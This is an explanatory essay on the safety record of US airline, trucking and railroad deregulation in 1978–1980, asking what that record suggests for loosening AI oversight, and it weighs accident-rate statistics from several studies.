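# What safety records after transportation deregulation suggest about loosening AI oversight

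## What did the laws of 1978 to 1980 deregulate, and what did they leave alone?

Between 1978 and 1980, the US Congress passed three laws that removed most federal control over what airlines, trucking companies and railroads could charge, where they could operate and who could enter the business. Travel and freight became cheaper, and over the following decades fatal accidents became rarer relative to traffic. This record raises the question of whether looser oversight of AI companies would also be safe.

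*Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026), an opinion piece in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as an example of companies taking control of the officials who regulate them. In 40 years, the Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a large airline on the main interstate routes). By the 1970s, though, the Board regulated fares and routes, while a different agency inspected the aircraft and kept its powers after deregulation.

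### Two kinds of regulation in separate hands

Economic regulation is government control of prices, routes, services and market entry. Safety regulation is government rules, inspections and penalties meant to prevent accidents. Economic deregulation removes only the first kind and leaves the safety rules in place. In transport, separate agencies handled the two kinds, so Congress could close one agency and keep the other.

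According to Navasarkian's *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (2022), a single 1938 law put airline prices, routes and safety standards under federal control, and in 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt divided the work between two agencies. One, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), decided which airlines could fly, on which routes and at what fares. Safety later went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also runs air traffic control and is now part of the Department of Transportation. *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours deregulation, stresses that the 1978 Act left safety regulation unchanged. FindLaw, a legal reference site with less at stake, agrees that the FAA went on regulating safety.

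The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had been the economic regulator of railroads since 1887 and of trucking since 1935. *Deregulation and Safety* (Savage 2003) explains that a railroad had to publish its prices, could not offer a customer a private discount, and needed the ICC's approval to change a price. *Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage 1988), a summary of a conference on the subject, explains that the ICC severely limited the entry of new trucking companies and let existing ones agree on rates through associations called rate bureaus.

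Agencies inside the Department of Transportation regulated safety on rails and roads. In 1970 Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration authority to make rules in every area of railroad safety, and the agency wrote track standards and hired inspectors who could penalise railroads for breaking them. Several agencies oversaw truck safety. According to *Gearing Up for Safety* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, one agency set standards for new vehicles while another supervised drivers and the companies' operations. The study judged this arrangement badly fragmented. None of these safety agencies depended on the price controls that Congress was about to dismantle.

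### What each Act changed

In the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, the U.S. Congress told the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) to place "maximum reliance on competitive market forces". An airline that wanted to start a domestic service now had to show that it was fit, willing and able to provide it, but no longer had to prove that the public needed it, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*. The Act allowed three years for ending route controls and five for ending fare controls. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, CAB chairman Alfred Kahn had in effect freed the airlines well before those deadlines. The CAB closed on January 1, 1985. To protect small communities, Congress guaranteed ten years of continued service to every city that airlines were certified to serve when the Act passed.

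Congress added duties on safety. It declared in section 107 that deregulation should bring "no diminution of the high standard of safety" that air travel had reached, and it ordered the Secretary of Transportation to report every year on accidents, violations of safety rules and the staff the FAA needed for enforcement. Section 105 barred the states from enforcing any law on an airline's rates, routes or services, all of which are economic matters. Overriding state laws with a federal law on the same matter is called preemption, and it has also become a point of dispute in AI bills.

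The U.S. Congress turned next to trucking. The *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* required the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to license any company that was fit, willing and able and whose service met some public demand, unless objectors showed that the service would be against the public interest. A carrier already in the market before deregulation could no longer win that argument merely by pointing to the business it would lose. Carriers could raise or lower a rate by about 10 percent a year without the ICC ruling on whether it was reasonable. The act also limited what rate bureaus could vote on and ended rules that forced trucks onto roundabout routes. The reform was moderate as written and left the ICC a good deal of authority, but according to the Cato Institute, the ICC's chairman, Darius Gaskins, read the law as taking the industry largely out of the Commission's oversight.

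The Motor Carrier Act kept the existing truck safety rules, which Congress later strengthened during the 1980s. Section 30 added a requirement that trucking companies carry insurance or equivalent backing of at least $750,000, and $5 million for bulk loads of the most dangerous materials, although the Secretary of Transportation could lower these amounts for the first few years. Congress asked for an estimate of the requirement's effect on safety, so it evidently saw insurance as more than a way to compensate victims. Insurers have reason to charge dangerous carriers more, and a carrier that cannot get insurance cannot lawfully operate.

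Congress only partly deregulated the railroads. Before 1980 the government regulated almost all rail rates, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The U.S. Congress's *Staggers Rail Act of 1980* let railroads set their own rates, sign confidential contracts with customers and abandon loss-making lines more quickly. But where a railroad faced no effective competition, the ICC could still decide whether its price was reasonable. According to the Cato Institute, a customer with no other railroad or means of transport could appeal once the railroad's revenue from a shipment passed 180 percent of the shipment's variable cost, the part of cost that rises and falls with traffic. In the mid-1990s the federal board that replaced the ICC estimated that 16 percent of rail traffic was still subject to rate regulation, according to *Staggers Rail Act Impact*, a Federal Railroad Administration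 summary. Regulators also kept control over mergers. In June 2026 WTOP, a Washington news outlet, reported that they were reviewing an $85 billion merger between Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern.

The Staggers Act left the Federal Railroad Administration's inspectors in place. The Act's policy goals include running railroads "without detriment to the public health and safety" and promoting a safe and efficient system by letting railroads earn adequate revenues. Congress expected pricing freedom to help pay for railroad safety, but it did not write a similar expectation into the airline Act.

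### Why Congress acted, and what followed

The industries' finances explain that difference. The railroads were failing. Airlines and trucking companies had grown inefficient behind their protections, but the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress later commissioned to study the railroads, points out that neither industry was in financial distress.

Airline passengers paid for the protection through higher fares. Stuart Eizenstat, who was not a neutral source because he had been President Jimmy Carter's chief domestic policy adviser, describes the industry in *Jimmy Carter (1977-1981)*. Ten airlines carried more than 90 percent of interstate traffic, and the CAB approved no new routes from 1969 to 1973. Continental Airlines waited eight years for permission to fly between San Diego and Denver. Flights within California, which the CAB did not control, cost far less than comparable interstate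 flights. Because airlines could not compete on price, they competed by offering frequent departures and new aircraft. According to Moses and Savage, this competition raised costs, the CAB almost always granted higher fares to cover them, and another round of spending soon used up the gain.

Regulation similarly protected trucking companies from competition. Their rate bureaus were exempt from antitrust law, so competitors could discuss prices that companies in other industries had to set alone. When unions won higher pay, the ICC let companies pass the increase on to customers. Eizenstat singles out a rule that stopped many trucks from picking up a load for the trip home, so they drove back empty. The companies and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought deregulation.

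The old rules no longer protected the railroads. Trucks had taken their most valuable freight, while the ICC held down their rates on bulk goods and made it hard to close lines with little traffic. By the late 1970s bankrupt or rescued railroads ran about a fifth of the industry's track. The federal government had merged several of them into Conrail, which needed more than $7 billion in subsidies between 1976 and 1981. In the Staggers Act of 1980, Congress estimated that the industry would be short $16 billion to $20 billion in capital by 1985. Two years earlier the Secretary of Transportation had warned that the railroads would soon lack the resources to operate safely, and their run-down track was already causing derailments.

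Prices fell after deregulation, though not only because of it. Moses and Savage calculate that the average airline fare per mile, after inflation, dropped 23 percent between 1977 and 1986, after rising 17.7 percent in the nine years before the reforms began. Passengers flew 366 billion miles in 1986, up from 226 billion in 1977. Cheaper fuel accounts for some of the fall in fares, and rising incomes for some of the growth in travel. In trucking done under contract for particular customers, real revenue per ton-mile fell by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 1984, three times the earlier pace. Real rail rates were 46 percent lower in 2025 than in 1981, according to *What Is the Staggers Rail Act of 1980?* by the Association of American Railroads, a trade group.

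The number of trucking firms more than doubled after the Act, with some 19,000 more in business by 1987. The number of large railroads, however, fell from 39 in 1980 to 7 in 2000 as failing companies left the market and others merged. Between 1980 and 1985, the operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) of the 20 largest trucking firms fell from 6.0 to 3.6 percent. The railroads, which had started out in far worse financial shape, grew stronger.

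### The fears, and how to measure them

Thinner margins were what worried the critics. Safety rules set a minimum, and under economic regulation many carriers had gone beyond it in training, maintenance and equipment, building up a safety margin that no law obliged them to keep. Price competition could wear that margin away without anyone repealing a single safety rule. In the hearings before the Acts and the debates that followed, opponents and scholars described several ways it might happen:

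- Established carriers would cut costs by skimping on maintenance and training and by keeping old aircraft and trucks in service.
- New companies would arrive with inexperienced managers and poorly paid staff, and some would be "fly-by-night" operators that took their profit and left before customers discovered how unsafe they were.
- Companies close to bankruptcy would gamble on safety, because bankruptcy would shield them from the claims after a major crash.
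- Truck drivers would speed and skip rest to meet tight schedules, and pilots would come under pressure to fly tired, in bad weather or with faulty equipment.

Looking back in 2003, Savage thought these fears entirely reasonable, because economic theory gave every reason to expect safety to decline, especially in trucking and aviation. Eizenstat, however, writes that Carter freed these industries "without compromising health or safety". Accident statistics can help decide between that prediction and Eizenstat's claim, but only if we are careful about what they measure.

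Accident counts are a poor guide to safety when traffic is growing. The Office of Technology Assessment found that accidents involving heavy trucks killed between 4,000 and 5,000 people a year for about a decade, while trucks travelled more and more miles, so deaths per mile fell. Analysts therefore use accident rates, which divide accidents by a measure of activity, such as departures, vehicle miles or train miles.

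The denominator of an accident rate should reflect what exposes people to danger. Most airline accidents happen during take-off and landing, so accidents per departure is a better measure than accidents per mile, which would make an airline with long flights look safer than one with short flights. For railroad deaths, Savage uses three denominators: hours worked for employees, the national population for trespassers, and registered motor vehicles for people killed at road crossings.

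With trucks the choice changes the size of the improvement. Moses and Savage report that deaths of car occupants in accidents with trucks, per mile driven by cars, fell 21 percent from 1978 to 1985. Fatal truck accidents per million truck miles fell from 0.064 in 1978 to 0.054 in 1983–85, a drop of about 15 percent. The two figures do not count quite the same thing, since one has deaths on top and the other has fatal accidents. Most of the lesson lies underneath, and a simple identity shows it:

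deaths per car mile = deaths per truck mile × (truck miles ÷ car miles)

If trucks kill 100 car occupants in each of two years while car travel grows by 25 percent and truck travel by 10 percent, deaths fall by 20 percent per car mile but only 9 percent per truck mile. The extra drop per car mile comes from motorists driving more, as they did in the early 1980s, partly because fuel was cheap.

Moses and Savage prefer the car-mile figure because it describes a motorist's risk on a given journey, and they leave the truck-mile figure to trucking firms and their insurers. The car-mile figure is the right measure of a motorist's risk, but the truck-mile rate, which improved less, is the fairer test of whether deregulated trucking companies operated more dangerously.

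## Did flying become more dangerous after 1978?

Flying did not become more dangerous after 1978. Accidents per departure and a passenger's chance of dying on a flight both kept falling. But the accident rate had been falling since at least the mid-1950s, so the later decline is weak evidence that deregulation did no harm. Flying might have become even safer under the old controls. Deregulation also moved some passengers onto smaller, riskier aircraft and drew others out of their cars, and the large airlines' accident rate doesn't capture either change.

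### The trend before and after

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its *Statistical Reviews* define an accident as an event between boarding and leaving an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Most accidents under this definition involve no deaths.

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, took the accidents per million departures of large US scheduled airlines from 1955 to 1990. She fitted a trend line to the years before deregulation, 1955–77, and extended it past 1978. The later accident rates lay close to it. Rose also ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors. In simplified form:

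ln(accident rate) = a + b × year + c × D

Because the equation uses the logarithm of the rate, b is roughly the percentage change in the accident rate in an ordinary year. If D is 0 before deregulation and 1 afterwards, c measures any sudden jump in the rate. If D counts the years since deregulation, c measures any slowing of the decline. Rose tried both versions, and c did not differ significantly from zero in either.

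The rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend line. Rose thought four years were too few to separate a real rise from chance, and she doubted that an effect appearing ten years later should be attributed to deregulation. Savage fitted a trend to the fatal accident rate for 1960 to 1978, using five-year averages to smooth out good and bad years, and extended it to 2002. The actual rate followed this trend except around 1989 and 1990. It returned to the trend during the 1990s, so the rise looks temporary.

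Passengers' risk of death also fell, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on accidents. Rose cites a calculation by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins that a passenger on a US domestic jet had a 1 in 2.5 million chance of dying per flight in 1971–78 and a 1 in 7.4 million chance in 1979–86, although they thought new airlines had kept the risk from falling further. But Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, found that deaths per million passengers boarding the trunk airlines hardly changed, at 0.36 in 1970–78 and 0.38 in 1979–85. That measure depends heavily on the size of the aircraft that crash, and the later period includes a 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago that killed 273 people. Fatal accidents per million departures on the same airlines fell from 0.38 to 0.22, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

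### Why a falling rate proves little

Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the trend tests, though they look more impressive. McKenzie (1991), who also wanted to deregulate airports and air traffic control, counted an average of 21.6 accidents a year on the major airlines' domestic routes in 1978–90, compared with 46.5 in 1955–77, in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, found that the accident rate of large jet airlines was 36 percent lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78.

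Much of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. Oster and Zorn credit the long decline to better aircraft, air traffic control and pilot training, particularly in simulators, all of which were under way before 1978. Aircraft design still makes a large difference. Airbus, which has a commercial interest in promoting new aircraft, reports in *Fatal Accidents* that the newest generation of jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025, about a third of the previous generation's rate.

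Extending the old trend is meant to account for such progress, but it assumes that technology would have kept cutting accidents by the same percentage every year. Savage suggests that it may not have, because the 25 years before deregulation brought modern air traffic control and second-generation jets, and the next 25 may have brought nothing comparable. If so, airlines that stayed on the old trend improved more than technology alone would explain. If technology instead advanced faster than the trend assumes, deregulation could have offset some of the safety gains without visibly changing the trend.

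Chance can also hide small effects. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 24 accidents for 1990. Chance alone would typically move such a count by about five either way (the square root of 24), so a 10 percent rise in the underlying risk could go unnoticed for years. The trend tests make a large decline in safety very unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

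### What set off the accidents

Oster and Zorn looked instead at the causes of accidents. If airlines were skimping on maintenance, equipment should have failed more often. If they were hiring inexperienced pilots or overworking them, pilot error should have caused more accidents. If crowded hub airports were overloading controllers, air traffic control mistakes should also have caused more accidents.

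Oster and Zorn read the NTSB's accident summaries for domestic scheduled flights and sorted each accident by the event that began it. An accident that started with a mechanical or electrical fault counted as equipment failure even if other things went wrong. The NTSB often blames the crew for responding badly to a storm, but they usually put such accidents under weather. They reserved pilot error for plain mistakes, such as trying to land without lowering the landing gear. They admitted that these judgements were subjective. They wanted to apply the same rules to every year so that they could compare the kinds of accident over time.

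The table gives the results, in accidents per million departures, for the trunk airlines and the local service airlines, smaller jet carriers that the CAB had licensed to serve small communities.

| Event that began the accident | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seatbelt not fastened in turbulence | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
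| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private or other small aircraft nearby | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Accidents that began with weather make a rough comparison group, because an airline's budget does not affect the weather. These accidents fell 60 percent. Accidents that began with pilot error fell about as much, and those that began with equipment failure fell further. Widespread corner-cutting would have produced the opposite pattern.

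The "other" category grew partly because the NTSB had not yet published its findings on nine accidents from 1984 and 1985. The result would hold even if every "other" accident in the later period had been an equipment failure, because the equipment rate would then have been 0.93, still well below 1.49.

Aircraft design is a more serious problem. Oster and Zorn did not try to separate faults that better maintenance would have caught from faults that it would not. Newer aircraft break down less, which could have hidden some decline in maintenance, although Rose cites a study of jet engine records that found no change in the chance of an engine shutdown. Oster and Zorn's data also stop in 1985, only seven years after the Act.

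### Small towns and smaller aircraft

Before 1978, airlines used profits from busy routes to keep jets flying to small towns. Afterwards they moved the jets to longer and busier routes, and commuter airlines, which flew mostly propeller aircraft with 60 seats or fewer, took over many small-town services. From 1979 to 1985, 1.27 passengers died for every million who boarded a commuter flight, more than three times the trunk airlines' rate of 0.38. Critics who put the commuter rate at 10 to 30 times the trunk rate were counting deaths per mile.

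Oster and Zorn thought that even the threefold gap overstated what small-town passengers had lost. Their correction, as Rose sets it out, has two parts. The commuter airlines that replaced jets were mostly large ones, and the 20 largest had only 0.67 deaths per million passengers. Commuter flights also made fewer stops. On 60 routes where commuter airlines had replaced jets, the average number of stops on the way fell from 0.59 to 0.30, so a trip took 1.30 take-offs where it had taken 1.59. Since most of the danger lies in take-off and landing, the risk per trip is roughly the death rate times the number of take-offs:

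- Jet: 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 deaths per million trips
- Large commuter airline: 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 deaths per million trips

The commuter trip was still about 45 percent riskier, or one extra death in every 3.7 million trips. Moses and Savage accept that these passengers, who made just under 10 percent of all air trips, lost some safety.

The figure of 0.60 is less certain than it looks. Local service airlines, not trunk airlines, had flown 45 of the 60 routes, and their death rate fell from 0.65 per million passengers in 1970–78 to 0.01 in 1979–85. Using the earlier rate makes the jets look more dangerous than the commuter airlines, while using the later rate makes them look more than 50 times safer. The later rate is probably due largely to luck, since local service airlines had fatal accidents as often per departure as trunk airlines did. The trunk airlines' death rate is a sensible middle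 value, but the size of the safety gap between the jets and the commuter airlines is uncertain.

Commuter airlines also offered more flights on these routes, 6.29 each weekday in 1986 compared with 2.88 in 1978, which attracted people who used to drive. Oster and Zorn estimated that making the same journeys by car caused 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million trips. On these figures, if there was about one former driver for every four former jet passengers, the lives saved among the drivers would have offset those lost among the jet passengers.

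More people would have died from the change if the FAA had not tightened its rules for commuter airlines in 1978, the year of the Act. The new rules required better-qualified pilots, more training and more thorough maintenance. Deaths per million commuter passengers fell from 2.65 in 1970–78 to 1.27 in 1979–85. Nearly all of the gain came from smaller companies, while the 20 largest commuter airlines barely improved, most likely because they had already adopted many of these practices. Commuter airlines later switched to larger and safer aircraft, and in 1997, according to Savage, most of them came under the same safety rules as the large jet airlines.

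Deregulation added a little risk for other passengers too, because airlines began routing more of them through hub airports. Rose cites figures showing that the share of trips with a change of plane rose from 27.3 percent in 1978 to 32.8 percent in 1990. The average number of flights per trip rose by about 4 percent. Rose calculates that, with these extra flights counted, accidents fell by 52 percent rather than 54 percent between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after it.

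### From the road to the air

Cheaper fares also drew people off the roads, where travel was much more dangerous. McKenzie and John Warner estimated that deregulation cut car travel by an average of 3.9 percent between 1979 and 1986, preventing just under 1,700 road deaths a year. By McKenzie's count, accidents on the major airlines' domestic routes killed about 122 people a year in 1978–90, so preventing that many road deaths would outweigh any plausible change in the safety of flying itself.

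Rose found the estimate too large to believe. It implies 43 billion fewer car miles a year, or 86 billion passenger miles moved from road to air if each car carried two people. Airline traffic grew by only about 140 billion passenger miles between 1975 and 1985, so former drivers would account for most of the growth, leaving little room for people who were simply travelling more. McKenzie himself estimated that deregulation added 671 billion passenger miles of air travel between 1978 and 1988, or about 61 billion a year. That is less than the 86 billion a year that would have moved from the roads.

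Moses and Savage doubted McKenzie and Warner's method, which measured deregulation with a variable that switches on after 1978, as in one version of Rose's test. Such a variable also captures the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. For example, the oil price shocks of the 1970s may have changed how much people drove.

McKenzie also offered a much lower estimate of 27 lives saved a year, using the FAA's assumption that only 5 percent of the extra air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. Lance Bylow and Savage arrived at 200 to 300 lives a year between 1978 and 1988. The estimates differ partly because of different death rates per mile, but mostly because of different guesses about how many of the new passengers would have driven. Moses and Savage pointed out that data on how those passengers used to travel could help resolve the disagreement.

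The middle estimate is the most believable of the three. Rose calculated that even a fifth of McKenzie and Warner's effect would save more than 300 lives a year. Either figure is larger than the average annual deaths on the major airlines' domestic routes, so deregulation probably saved lives overall even if it slightly slowed the improvement in air safety. The saving came from lower fares and more flights, not from anything the airlines did to make flying safer. The effect may have been the reverse in some places. *Impacts of Airline Deregulation* (Peterson 2018) describes small airports that ended up with poor service or none, and some of their former passengers presumably drove instead.

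### The record to the end of 2025

The rate of fatal accidents on large US airlines fell between the 1990s and the 2000s, when it should have risen if price competition had been slowly wearing away the airlines' safety margin. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics lists 34 fatal accidents in the 1990s, or 0.38 per million departures, and 19 in 2000–2009, or 0.18 per million, excluding the four flights hijacked on September 11, 2001. The comparison is imperfect because aircraft with 10 to 30 seats were added to the count in 1997, but small aircraft had the worse record, so adding them is unlikely to explain the fall.

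Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, reproduces NTSB figures in *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers* (2022), which lists only two fatal accidents on scheduled flights between 2010 and 2021, each killing one person. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* lists no deaths aboard major airlines in 2022, and the council also found none in 2024. The chart site Voronoi, also using NTSB data, shows no fatal accidents for 2023.

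That run ended on January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and three on the helicopter. In November a cargo MD-11 crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, killing 14 people, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). More people died on the regional jet than had died aboard scheduled US airliners in the previous fifteen years combined. Fatal accidents are so rare that a single year is weak evidence of a trend.

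The worldwide fatal accident rate averaged one per 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–16, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). Airlines in countries with very different economic rules contributed to that improvement, which is another reason to credit better aircraft and safety practices for much of the decline in the American accident rate.

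## Did trucks become more dangerous after 1980?

Trucks had more accidents in the years after 1980 but fewer fatal accidents per mile, so both sides of the deregulation debate had accurate figures to cite. Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* mentions a claim by Brock Adams, a former Secretary of Transportation, that accidents had increased because competition led trucking companies to spend less on safety. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that heavy trucks had 15 percent more accidents in 1986 than in 1981. But Moses and Savage reported that fatal accidents per truck mile fell by about 15 percent between 1978 and 1983–85.

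The fatal accident rate is the more reliable figure, and several studies that tried to isolate the effect of the 1980 Act found no harm to road safety. Deregulation may still have caused more deaths by moving freight from trains to trucks, and a truck accident rate doesn't measure that effect.

### Why the accident count rose

Trucks also drove more, which accounts for most or all of the 15 percent increase in accidents. The Office of Technology Assessment thought accidents had grown slightly faster than truck travel. But trucks over 10,000 pounds drove 16.5 percent more miles in 1986 than in 1981, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of federal data. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the accident estimate came from a sample and covered only trucks over 26,000 pounds. The accident rate was probably about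 flat over those five years.

The accident reports that carriers sent to the government are a worse guide. Interstate trucking companies had to report any accident that caused at least $2,000 of property damage, and that threshold stayed the same while prices rose. If repair costs and cargo values go up by half, a crash that used to cost $1,500 costs $2,250 and enters the count, even if driving is no worse. The Department of Transportation later corrected for this by applying a $2,000 threshold in constant prices. Moses and Savage report that, with this correction, accidents per truck mile fell by about 30 percent between 1978 and 1985.

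The real fall was probably smaller than the reported one. Carriers filed these reports themselves, wanted to look safe to their customers, and could easily leave out minor crashes. Companies that operated within a single state did not have to report non-fatal accidents to the federal government. Moses and Savage still believed the decline was real, because fatal and non-fatal accidents usually move together and the fatal rate had also fallen, though by only 15 percent. We would expect a gap of that size between the two declines if carriers were leaving out a growing share of their accidents.

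### Deaths per mile

Deaths are much harder to leave out, and the federal count goes back to 1975. The table uses IIHS's figures for all trucks over 10,000 pounds, a wider group than the heavy trucks involved in 4,000 to 5,000 deaths a year. The last column divides deaths by miles.

| Year | Deaths in large-truck crashes | Truck miles (billions) | Deaths per 100 million truck miles |
|---|---|---|---|
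| 1975 | 4,483 | 81.3 | 5.51 |
| 1979 | 6,702 | 109.0 | 6.15 |
| 1986 | 5,579 | 126.7 | 4.40 |
| 1996 | 5,142 | 183.0 | 2.81 |
| 2006 | 5,027 | 222.5 | 2.26 |
| 2007 (new mileage method) | 4,822 | 304.2 | 1.59 |
| 2009 | 3,380 | 288.3 | 1.17 |
| 2015 | 4,094 | 279.8 | 1.46 |
| 2022 | 5,969 | 331.3 | 1.80 |
| 2024 | 5,340 | 329.6 | 1.62 |

The death rate rose from 1975 to a peak in 1979, the year before Congress deregulated trucking, and by 1986 it was 28 percent lower. Airlines had been getting safer for decades before they were deregulated, so the obvious test was to extend the earlier trend and compare it with what followed. For trucks, that test would make deregulation look much safer than it should, because the earlier trend was upward. Four years of increases are also too few to establish a trend, and they began when the economy was weak and there was less freight to carry.

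### Safer routes

Deregulation directly improved road safety in one way, by letting carriers move mileage to the interstate highways. The Interstate Commerce Commission had required many carriers to use particular routes, often through designated "gateway" cities, and some of those routes ran along two-lane country roads. Moses and Savage, who call the old routing rules "absolutely insane", think trucking differs from aviation in this respect, because the reform itself contributed to safety.

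Trucks had far more fatal accidents per mile on small rural roads than on rural interstates. The Office of Technology Assessment collected rates for trucks pulling a single trailer. For every 100 million miles, 1.87 of these trucks were in fatal accidents on rural interstates, 3.80 on other main rural highways, 6.49 on minor rural arterials and 13.67 on the smaller roads that feed them. Opposing traffic explains much of this difference. Head-on collisions made up 3.3 percent of heavy-truck accidents but 29 percent of the fatal ones, and they rarely happen on divided highways.

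Better routes probably explain part of the 15 percent decline in the fatal accident rate, but not all of it. By a rough calculation, if 5 percent of truck miles shifted from minor rural arterials to rural interstates, the fatal rate would fall by 0.05 × (6.49 − 1.87), or about 0.23 per 100 million miles. That is about 4 percent of the overall tractor-trailer rate of 5.5 in 1984. Roughly a fifth of all truck miles would have had to move to produce the whole decline.

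The end of roundabout routes also removed some truck miles. The accident rate per mile does not reflect this benefit, because a truck that takes a shorter road has fewer accidents and fewer miles in about the same proportion. Cheaper freight, however, put more trucks on the road, so motorists met more of them even if each truck was as safe as before.

### What the statistical studies found

Early research on trucking asked only whether lower prices led carriers to spend less on safety. Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, argued that this left out the freedom to choose routes and the change in how far companies drove in total. A simplified equation shows how the three fit together:

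accidents = (interstate miles × interstate accident rate) + (other miles × accident rate on other roads)

Price pressure could raise both accident rates if carriers cut back on maintenance or drivers went without rest. Route freedom moves miles from the second bracket to the first, where the rate is lower. Changes in total mileage make both brackets larger or smaller. The net effect could therefore be more accidents or fewer, and only accident data can show which. Traynor and McCarthy estimated their model and found that deregulation had not made the highways less safe and may have made them safer.

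Two related results agree with this. In his doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety*, Traynor concluded that the Act had improved the safety of trucks relative to other vehicles. Alexander also cites work by Traynor that found deregulation had lowered accident rates in California. The three results are not independent, since Traynor worked on all of them and McCarthy supervised the thesis.

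Alexander doubted that California represented the whole country. He also criticised simple comparisons of accident rates before and after 1980, which cannot show what caused the change. He pooled accident, injury and death rates from the states, which makes it possible to control for lasting differences in how dangerous their roads are. He thought it important to account for how strictly each state enforced speed limits and inspected trucks.

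He saw reasons to expect either result. The doubling in the number of trucking firms could mean more congestion and more inexperienced drivers. Truckers who owned their vehicles might drive faster and longer to stay in business. But wages fell, and economists usually assume that employers must pay extra for risky jobs, so a company that paid less might have had to offer safer trucks or better training to keep its drivers. This last argument seems weak to me for trucking in the 1980s, because it assumes that drivers could judge how safe a company was and could find work elsewhere.

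In national figures for 1970 to 2001, alcohol consumption, unemployment and rail freight volume all had significant effects on truck accidents, while the 1980 Act had no statistically significant adverse effect. This does not show that the Act had no effect. One country over 32 years provides few observations, and Congress tightened truck safety enforcement soon after it deregulated, so a variable for the Act would also capture some of the effect of that enforcement.

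The evidence that fits worst with the case for deregulation concerns truckers who had always been exempt from ICC control, such as those carrying farm produce, and so had competed freely on price. In Oregon in 1984, exempt interstate carriers had the highest rate of accidents for which the truck was at fault. Federal roadside inspectors found somewhat more violations on exempt trucks than on those of ICC-licensed companies. But some exempt carriers were also outside the federal safety rules, so their poor record may be the result of missing safety regulation rather than free competition. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that changes in who was covered made the inspection figures hard to interpret.

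### Trucks compared with everything else on the road

Roads became safer for everyone after 1980, so the falling death rate for trucks partly reflects changes outside the trucking industry. Savage attributes the general improvement to better vehicles, better emergency medicine, seat belts and changing attitudes to drink-driving. According to IIHS, the share of passenger-vehicle drivers killed in crashes who were over today's legal alcohol limit fell from 51 percent in 1982 to 33 percent in 1997. Among truck drivers killed in crashes, it fell from 17 to 4 percent.

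When fewer motorists drive drunk, trucks have fewer accidents even if truckers drive no more safely, because many truck accidents are not the trucker's fault. The California Highway Patrol found the truck at fault in 43 to 53 percent of heavy-truck collisions. A study for the American Automobile Association found the other driver responsible in 69 percent of fatal truck accidents in Michigan.

Comparing trucks with other vehicles is a fairer test, and Savage found some evidence that trucks improved more. The fatal crash rate of large trucks fell faster than the average for all vehicles, although new trucking firms had poorer safety records than established ones. Traynor's thesis similarly concluded that trucks had improved relative to other vehicles, and attributed this to the Act.

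Truck drivers' own deaths are another check, because a trucker who speeds or drives exhausted is often among the victims. Deaths of truck occupants per 100 million truck miles fell by two-thirds, from 1.16 in 1980 to 0.38 in 1992. Deaths of passenger-vehicle occupants in truck crashes fell by just over a third, from 3.44 to 2.17. But increased seat belt use could explain a good deal of the truckers' gain. A 1982 survey found that more than 93 percent of tractor-trailer drivers were not wearing one. In 2022, only 15 percent of truck occupants in fatal crashes were unbelted, according to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022*.

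### Freight that moved from rail to road

Moving a ton of freight by truck kills more people than moving it by train. Deregulation could therefore have increased deaths by leading customers to switch from trains to trucks, even if no individual truck became more dangerous. The economist Kenneth Boyer estimated that deregulating both industries moved enough freight onto the roads to cause at least 30 extra deaths a year and perhaps as many as 230.

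That is between 0.5 and 4 percent of the roughly 5,600 people who died in large-truck crashes each year in the mid-1980s. Such a loss would be almost invisible in the national total, and it would not raise the death rate per truck mile, because the extra deaths come with extra miles. Savage nevertheless considers the effects of shifts between forms of transport huge compared with the safety effects within each industry. Airline deregulation drew people off the roads, and Savage and Bylow estimate that cheaper flights prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year. That probably exceeds the number of deaths caused by freight moving onto the roads, though the top of Boyer's range comes close to cancelling the gain.

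Boyer's range is wide, and deregulation could have shifted freight toward either trucks or railroads. Trucks were already taking freight from the railroads before 1980, but the Staggers Act let the railroads compete to win it back. Any estimate of the deaths due to deregulation therefore depends on a guess about how much freight would have shifted to trucks anyway.

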